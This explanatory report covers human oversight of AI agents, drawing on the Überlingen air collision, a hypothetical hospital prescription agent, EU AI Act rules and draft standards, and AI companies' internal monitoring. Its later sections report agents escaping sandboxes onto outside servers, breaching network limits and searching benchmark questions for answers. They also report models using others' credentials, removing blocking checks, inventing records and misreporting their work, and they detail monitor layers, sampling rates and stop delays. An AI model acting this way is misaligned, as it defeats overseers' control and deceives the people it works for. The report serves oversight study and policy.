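On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes how a controller and an automatic system gave the passenger jet opposite instructions.

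The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The visual collision warning was unavailable while technicians worked on the radar system, but the controller did not know this. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the passenger jet to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two planes issued coordinated instructions for the cargo plane to descend and the passenger jet to climb. The cargo crew obeyed. The passenger crew had already started to descend and continued, although the copilot questioned this twice. The aviation journalist David Learmount notes that the controller repeated the order to descend shortly after the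 automatic instruction to climb, which may have confirmed the crew's decision. The cargo crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller did not notice the message.

Either plane could have descended safely if the other had climbed. The automatic systems had coordinated their instructions to the two crews, but the controller did not know what those instructions were. When the passenger jet's crew followed the controller, the coordinated instructions no longer worked for either plane. International rules on the system were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the passenger jet's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

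Three months after the crash, the investigators recommended that pilots follow the automatic instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. They later recommended sending these instructions to controllers automatically.

Precedence should therefore go to whichever safeguard has the better information for that decision, rather than always to the human, and everyone needs to know the order beforehand. The collision-avoidance system deserves priority because it has a narrow task, recent data and a direct link to the other plane. An AI monitor that reads prescriptions has none of these advantages over a pharmacist who has just spoken to the patient.

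The hospital group could face a similar conflict. A pharmacist might stop a drug because it is damaging a patient's kidneys, while an automatic rule sends a week's emergency supply because the renewal is overdue. The pharmacist's decision should prevail, and the emergency rule should check for it before sending anything. If an AI monitor blocks a renewal that the pharmacist has approved, the block could hold until a second person reviews it, with a shorter deadline for medicines that patients cannot safely miss. In both cases, the pharmacist's screen should show what the automatic safeguard has done, which the controller in Zurich could not see.

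### From incidents to redesign

An intervention protects the patients affected that day, but it protects later ones only if someone uses it to improve the system. Article 9 makes risk management a continuous process and requires providers to use data collected after launch to evaluate new risks. The draft standard prEN 18228 has clauses on collecting, reviewing and acting on this information.

Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, changed one of its controls and added an item to a checklist. The SEC found that these changes mainly prevented the same problem from recurring. Knight had not examined whether it could block wrong orders from any system, whatever the cause, and ten months later it lost about 60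 times as much.

The hospital group would make the same mistake if it corrected only the date of kidney tests after the Friday update. The agent might also misread the dates of liver tests or a patient's last recorded weight. Reviewers should therefore look for similar faults and identify which safeguard should have limited the damage even if nobody had foreseen the cause.

Pharmacists' overrides provide more frequent evidence than serious incidents, but some of them are mistakes. If the pharmacist catches 70% of the 12 harmful renewals in the daily queue and wrongly stops 5% of the 88 sound ones, about a third of all overrides are wrong. The systemic team should check a sample of overrides before it changes the agent. The team also needs incident reports and random checks of renewals that went through, because there is no override when the pharmacist misses an error.

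The response should depend on what the team finds. If many correct overrides involve patients who have recently seen a specialist, the hospital group can immediately remove the agent's permission to renew their prescriptions. But this creates more work for the pharmacist. If 60 such patients a day were previously outside the pharmacist's queue, handling them takes another three hours. Meanwhile, the builder can redesign the agent to read specialists' letters properly, and the hospital can test it on the overridden cases and on new ones before restoring the permission.

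## What do law and technical standards require?

The EU's AI Act will make many of these safeguards mandatory by requiring human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. These requirements do not apply yet because an amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed them. Most of the technical standards meant to help companies follow the rules are still drafts.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

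The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's rules for AI systems apply to AI agents because its existing definitions cover them. The Act has no separate category for agents.

An agent can count as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of those products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing and border control.

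Routine prescribing is not in Annex III, so the prescription agent's high-risk status depends on whether it is a medical device. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent that suggests diagnoses is high-risk if its intended purpose fits the legal definition of a device. An agent that decides whether a drug still suits a patient would probably also fit that definition, while one that only books appointments would not.

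A company that sells a general-purpose agent cannot know whether a customer will use it to sort invoices or job applications. Nannini and colleagues advise such a company to prohibit high-risk uses in the contract and block them in the software, or else to design for the strictest rules it can foresee.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change a system's classification, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains. The agent builder therefore could not avoid the rules by having a pharmacist sign every renewal. Dividing the work among several agents would not avoid them either, because the draft guidelines treat agents that coordinate for one high-risk purpose as a single system. The law firm Freshfields notes a narrow exception for separable parts that do only procedural or preparatory work and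 do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. An agent that ranks job applicants will have to comply eight months before a prescription agent that counts as a medical device.

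Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a builder that sells its first prescription agent in 2027 could keep selling the same design after August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption is hard to apply to agents because their builders often replace the underlying language model. A new model could change an agent's behaviour far more than a new screen would, but the amendment's explanation of the exemption does not specify how large a change must be to count as significant. A builder might also delay a safety improvement to keep the exemption.

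The amendment also moved machinery out of the main system. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament had wanted to treat medical devices similarly, but they remain under the AI Act. However, the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. This power does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26.

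### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A thorough test before launch doesn't meet this requirement on its own.

Under **paragraph 2**, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. It must also address misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For the prescription agent, such misuse might include a tired pharmacist approving the last 30 renewals of a shift without opening them.

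Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

A person does not have to approve every action. In Nannini and colleagues' interpretation, the choice between prior approval, live intervention and later review depends on how much risk remains. The prescription agent could send some routine renewals without approval, but the builder would have to justify this in its risk assessment.

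**Paragraph 4** lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

| Ability | What the agent builder might supply |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A list of known weaknesses and an alarm for unusually few escalations |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Practice cases in which the agent is confidently wrong |
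| Interpret the output correctly | The date of the blood sample beside each kidney result |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Controls to edit a draft or cancel an order |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop function that settles unfinished renewals |

**Paragraph 5** adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces. Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans. Staff may not turn the visitor away because of the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

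If two reviewers each wrongly confirm 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 1% of them. If half of those mistakes have a shared cause, such as the same blurred photograph, the figure rises to about 5% under the beta-factor model.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake would do the most damage.

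### What Article 26 requires of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* would require a hospital group deploying a high-risk agent to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could matter a great deal in practice, because even a well-trained pharmacist may have very little of it when handling 2,000 renewals alone.

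The duty to follow instructions also narrows the gap that *Regulating AI Agents* identified between the checks a provider specifies and those a deployer must carry out. If the provider's instructions include checking all old kidney tests, a hospital that skips this check is probably not using the system as instructed. The hospital can still decide who does the check, because it is free to organise its own staff and resources.

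The amendment has weakened a related duty that covers all AI systems. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If the hospital group has reason to believe that the agent presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the agent and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After the Friday update, the medical director sent more cases to pharmacists but left the agent running, which might not satisfy the duty to suspend it. Suspending the agent would delay other patients' medicine, so the hospital needs enough staff to renew urgent prescriptions by hand. After a serious incident, the hospital group must immediately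 inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. For a system that renews prescriptions, six months may be too short if a drug damages patients' kidneys slowly and doctors notice only after eight months.

Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must also inform those people, so a job applicant would learn about the agent that ranked them. This duty would not cover patients if the prescription agent is high-risk only as a medical device, though other laws might require informing them.

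Most breaches of the high-risk rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the National Law Review.

### The draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to react, or what to do when nobody could react in time. Both subjects appear in prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the German public enquiry ran until 7 October.

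The section on risk management has headings for reaction time, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, overload and conflict, and reviewing oversight assignments. Knight Capital's losses and Waymo's backlog in San Francisco show why reaction time and overload matter.

The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the hospital group, a weekly search for patterns would be a retrospective review. If a pharmacist paused the agent after an alarm, that would be an alert-triggered intervention, and if a pharmacist watched renewals throughout a shift, that would be continuous monitoring.

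Other headings cover limits on residual risk when the deployer carries out the oversight, as well as awareness of automation bias and testing for it. For remote biometric identification, the draft has headings on keeping reviewers independent and preventing unreviewed identifications from getting through. The headings alone don't show how strict the requirements are. "Testing for automation bias" could mean a short exercise during development or repeated trials with working pharmacists, and the trials would give much better evidence.

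The draft has no special legal effect. It would become a harmonised standard only after it is published as a European standard and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that followed it would then be presumed to meet the parts of Article 14 that it covers.

### How the standards fit together

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 used to cover human oversight along with logging and transparency, as Nannini and colleagues describe, based on working documents from January 2026. By May, Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging, and Part 3 now covers only human oversight.

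| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management (Article 17) | Cited in the Official Journal, applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (Article 12) | Draft, submitted for enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight (Article 14) | Draft, German enquiry until 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 42105 | International guidance on human oversight | Draft, German enquiry until 16 February 2026 |

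EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers the provider's internal organisation, including governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that providers that follow it will be presumed to meet Article 17, on quality management. That presumption does not extend to Article 14, on human oversight, so a provider could have an excellent quality system and still supply a medical agent whose screen doesn't let staff spot a wrong dose.

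The subjects depend on one another. To prevent another Friday update, the builder would need a procedure for approving new model versions (quality management) and an assessment of what happens if the agent misreads a date (risk management). It would also need a record of which version handled each renewal (logging) and a way for pharmacists to notice and stop the fault (human oversight). Nannini and colleagues warn that a provider that chooses this route to compliance will need to follow more than one standard.

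The international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, is guidance, and following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues argue that it assumes a system with clear boundaries that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. That assumption fits software that marks possible tumours on X-rays better than a group of agents that pass work to one another. They also warn against treating a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a popular standard for managing AI, as a substitute for EN 18286. They say ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on risks to the organisation, while EN 18286 focuses on risks to people outside it.

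The process of writing the standards is also disputed. In late November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness from the organisations that develop them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A harmonised standard can largely determine what companies do to comply, so patients and pharmacists have an interest in how it defines adequate oversight.

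### Do the rules fit AI agents?

Article 14 requires oversight to match the risk, but the risk an agent poses can change with every action. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a credit-scoring model. A score near the cut-off for a loan needs closer attention than one far above it, because a small error could reverse the decision. They argue that software would have to assess each action before the agent takes it, then send it to a person with the right authority. They believe no existing system does this well enough to meet Article 14.

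Assessing actions one at a time would not be enough either, because the agent's final request in the invoice experiment looked harmless on its own. Nannini and colleagues also report that there are almost no validated ways to evaluate agents' behaviour. Results are hard to reproduce, partly because agents and their tools can behave differently from one run to the next.

When an agent has a narrow job, simple rules can provide some of the oversight a deployer needs. The prescription agent's escalation triggers already send riskier renewals to a pharmacist, and the deployer can plant errors to test how well this works. Such rules are much harder to write in advance for a general-purpose agent that can combine hundreds of tools.

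Nannini and colleagues add that an agent may learn to evade oversight. Its training text contains many examples of people and organisations doing so, and further training may accidentally reward it for hiding mistakes from a grader. An instruction to cooperate with overseers is therefore not a reliable safeguard, and a provider needs controls outside the model, such as the limits described earlier. This argument does not show how often agents in ordinary use would try to avoid supervision.

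Their boldest conclusion concerns *behavioural drift*, a gradual change in how an agent acts after its launch. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. An unplanned later change counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The researchers distinguish three kinds of change:

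- **Expected adaptation:** The agent chooses among tools that the provider has already tested and documented. This is not a substantial modification.
- **Continued learning:** The agent retrains itself on new cases. This may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it.
- **Emergent drift:** The agent's memory builds up over months, or it finds new ways to combine its tools, and its behaviour moves beyond what the provider assessed.

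EU product guidance was written for separate software updates, so it offers little help with an agent that changes slightly every day. If the provider cannot detect this drift, it cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when it was assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

The conclusion is persuasive for the agents it describes, but it does not cover every agent. A prescription agent with a fixed model, a short list of tools and no memory between patients can drift much less, and regular tests on the same past cases could reveal many changes. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the requirements were already binding, but the July amendment delays them until August 2028 for the prescription agent.

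Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* describes the Act as applying to AI systems whatever their architecture. With technology-neutral rules like these, legislators don't need to write a new law for each new design. A law specifically for agents would need a definition of "agent", on which experts still disagree, and companies could design products to fall just outside it. Article 14 already ties oversight to autonomy, so an agent that acts alone can need stronger measures than one that asks for approval before each step.

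These advantages settle whether the law should cover agents, but not whether builders know how to comply. Better standards and guidance could provide much of that knowledge without a separate law for agents. Nannini and colleagues found that the January drafts of the standards did not cover three risks: agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, and agents that connect to tools nobody has assessed. A presumption based on those drafts would have left out some of the most distinctive risks of agents.

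The 2026 amendment names "Agentic AI" in one place, a list of codes for the technologies an outside assessor is competent to examine. The code that names it covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, but another code covers systems built on general-purpose models. Most current agents are built on such models, so it is not obvious which code applies to them.

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that the Act's treatment of automation bias places too much weight on providers and on awareness. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but its causes also include design and working conditions, and deployers control many of those conditions. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because an authority would have to establish what an overseer was thinking. Laux and Ruschemeier suggested that harmonised standards should draw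 on current research into the bias. The trial in which wrong advice misled doctors despite 20 hours of AI training supports the scholars' doubts about relying on awareness alone.

### Guidance from Spain, Singapore and the United States

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, prefers a stricter approach than Article 14 requires. In a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025) generally recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. It advises against relying on the power to reverse an action afterwards, because some harm to people's rights may be difficult to undo.

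This advice is sensible for one of the guide's two examples, a public official who awards social benefits. It is less convincing for the other, a smart insulin pump whose doses a doctor must validate. Many pumps already adjust insulin while the patient sleeps, and waiting for a doctor could be dangerous. For the prescription agent, this approach would need 20 pharmacists a day.

AESIA's most useful suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether people notice. The provider would supply the mode, and the deployer would use it before launch and in training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a planted error in live work could become a real one. However, pharmacists who know they are being tested may be more careful than they are with real renewals. The guide dates from 10 December 2025, and AESIA planned to update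 it after the amendment to the AI Act.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It also recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and regular checks that this oversight still works. This is closer to the hospital group's mix of escalation triggers and planted errors than to AESIA's preference for validating every action.

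The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. A related request for information, open until 9 March, covered hidden instructions, corrupted training data, agents that exploit loopholes in their goals, and ways to identify agents and control their access. This work could help a hospital establish which agent acted and what it was allowed to do. It offers less help in judging how many prescription renewals a pharmacist can review, or whether the pharmacist is still paying attention.

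## How do AI companies oversee their own agents?

AI companies have the same problem as the hospital group, but their agents run on newer models and have far wider access. These agents write much of the companies' code and run many of their experiments, often before the public can use the same models.

### Why an AI company is a high-risk setting

Once OpenAI approves a model for internal use, employees can connect it to the internet, Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A faulty agent inside an AI company could weaken the safeguards meant to contain it, or damage the next model, which other companies then build into their own products. The harm could therefore spread further than that from a faulty prescription agent, which affects one hospital group's patients.

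*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own systems, warns about *scheming* models, which covertly work against their developers' aims. A company might unknowingly use such a model to automate its research, or even to replace its safety researchers. This is hypothetical, but agents have already weakened safeguards by mistake. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that turned off security alerts because it applied a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to the alerts too. The prescription agent would make a similar mistake if a pharmacist asked for fewer notifications and it switched off the alarm for unusually few escalations.

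A much more serious incident happened in July 2026 during one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), agents using an unreleased model escaped their isolated environment and coordinated through an improvised message board. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data. OpenAI had monitors for *misaligned* behaviour (behaviour that departs from what developers intend) but had not turned them on for these tests.

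California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

### The September pause

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well, for two weeks. The company also set time limits for dealing with alerts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

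On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that when the agent's search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried and failed to query other search engines directly. It also guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and searched the benchmark's questions for an answer. It then reached the live internet and a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions.

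OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which caused confusion about whether it should stop at all. Staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

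The monitors worked and the person who answered the alert responded properly, but there was a delay between noticing the problem and stopping the run. Bainbridge's argument about alarms applies here too, because people who expect a machine to act also need a way to tell when it has failed. If the automatic stop doesn't work, staff may assume that it wasn't triggered because nothing serious has happened.

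OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all tool use by those models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this as the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Agents now practise on stored web pages. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the new environment. According to Engadget, these models found ways to escape the virtual machines that isolate them, and OpenAI says it has addressed the weaknesses.

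### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI introduced a halt system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job receives an identification number when it starts. The job sends this number with every request to the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room that the job may continue. To stop a job, a researcher or a monitoring system cancels its authorisation in Control Room, and the engine rejects every later request.

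The refusal takes effect within 35 seconds. There is a delay because the system briefly stores recent authorisations to cope with the number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room itself fails, the engine refuses all requests, which is a sensible default for research because it can usually wait.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because researchers constantly write and change the code for individual jobs. Shutting down a job therefore doesn't depend on that job's code.

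The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction. If a monitor takes 15 minutes to raise an alert and staff use the full 30 minutes to decide, the agent can work for about 46 minutes before it stops. That would still be far better than in September, but shortening the 35 seconds would barely help, because nearly all of the delay comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

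Stopping the model's output doesn't undo what an agent has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may keep running without further output from the model. If an agent had already started a program on someone else's server, as in the Hugging Face incident, people would have to find and remove it separately.

CIOL also points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often staff have used it and how many stops were false alarms. False alarms matter because researchers who often lose work to them may press for looser rules.

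### Which runs OpenAI monitors

Nobody could approve every action of these agents by hand, and people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests anyway. OpenAI therefore uses AI monitors to select what a person sees, a system it described on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*.

OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting where the model uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest. According to Diario TI, the monitoring also covers most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

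An alert can pass through four layers, which Diario TI and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describe:

- **Activation probes:** small programs look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
- **AI reviewer:** a model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
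- **Investigator:** another AI agent reconstructs what happened, reads the full history and can run code to examine the evidence. One type looks for security incidents that need intervention, and another for behaviour worth studying.
- **Automated investigation:** for sensitive work, software compares the agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

The most urgent alerts go to the teams responsible for security and training. OpenAI sends activity from training runs for its strongest models and from internal Codex use directly to the AI reviewer, without screening it with the probes first. For other work, it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of what the probes have cleared, because it does not yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

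The random sample works best for problems that recur. If the probes miss a kind of behaviour every time, the sample has only a 5% chance of including any one instance, so it adds very little for a single serious incident. After 59 independent instances, the chance that it has included at least one is about 95%, though the reviewer still has to recognise the problem.

An AI model or program makes each decision before a case reaches a person, so the layers may share blind spots, as models from different companies often do. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and it also uses auditor agents, which keep changing a task to see whether a model will misbehave. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, or invented replacement records without telling the user.

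OpenAI also counts the monitors' flags during training and uses them when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. The same monitors are therefore part of both real-time and systemic oversight, so a blind spot could hide a single incident and also distort the trend that staff use to judge the whole run. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

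To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran this test itself and that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI also already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitors. The September alert is better evidence because it concerned a new incident, although it is only one case.

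### Reviews before a model moves on

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. In *research*, the model trains and works in isolated environments. In *internal deployment*, employees use it for practical work, and in *external deployment*, customers do. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI is less certain that the model will behave as intended, so it relies more on isolation and monitoring. Once employees connect the model to real systems, isolation offers less protection, and the model's behaviour and the controls in the software around it matter more. OpenAI writes that an internal advisory group may review its decisions and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This resembles the board-level oversight in Commitment 8, but "may" leaves open which decisions reach either body.

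The company has also introduced *safety cases*, which set out the evidence and assumptions behind the claim that an activity is safe enough. Every research job that runs an agent needs an approved safety case before Control Room will authorise it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

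The September incident shows both the use and the weakness of this approach. The safety case for that run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was true. Because OpenAI had written both down, staff could see which part of the argument had failed. However, the safety case had been approved even though the network was not secure.

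OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pressed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A cancelled release is stronger evidence of oversight than an organisation chart, because it costs the company money. The decision was probably easier because the predecessor was less than a month old, but thezvi notes that it left Anthropic with a clear edge among the most capable models.

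### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if they can finish it only by working around the rules.

OpenAI's agent did the opposite that month when its search tool stopped being useful. IANS reports that the reward signal in training correctly penalised this behaviour, but the agent did it anyway. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. A company can therefore choose the right rule and penalise violations, and still get a model that doesn't follow it.

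Microsoft's code is at an earlier stage. The company published the draft before using it in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Once Microsoft has trained models on the code, researchers could give those models tasks that they can complete only by breaking a restriction, and count how often the models stop.

### Outside assessors as a further layer

Companies describe most of these safeguards themselves, and outsiders have checked only a few. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found gaps in it. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI was expanding the system at the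 time, so the review does not describe the current version.

OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

Anthropic agreed to more generous terms in October. It gave six METR staff company computers, office space and tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Employees can share information with them much as they would with a colleague. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four *embedded assessors*, outside organisations that work with its internal systems. The five arrangements differ considerably:

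| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, but cannot block a report |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, samples of its work and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
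| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff, for four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, for six weeks | Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
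| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish what it learns |

METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes this part of the agreement. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. Both terms improve on the summer review because readers can at least learn that something important is missing.

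In November, METR published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could not veto the assessment, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that this evidence could help other developers go faster. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement for much of the result, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's alone.

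In return, binding agreements require METR's team to keep Anthropic's secrets, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other assessors have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and assessors in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

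Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank cannot choose its regulator. CNA reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI select their own assessors.

Access to employees is the main point of dispute at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx values conversations with employees because they can point out what assessors have overlooked. If an employee whom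 OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

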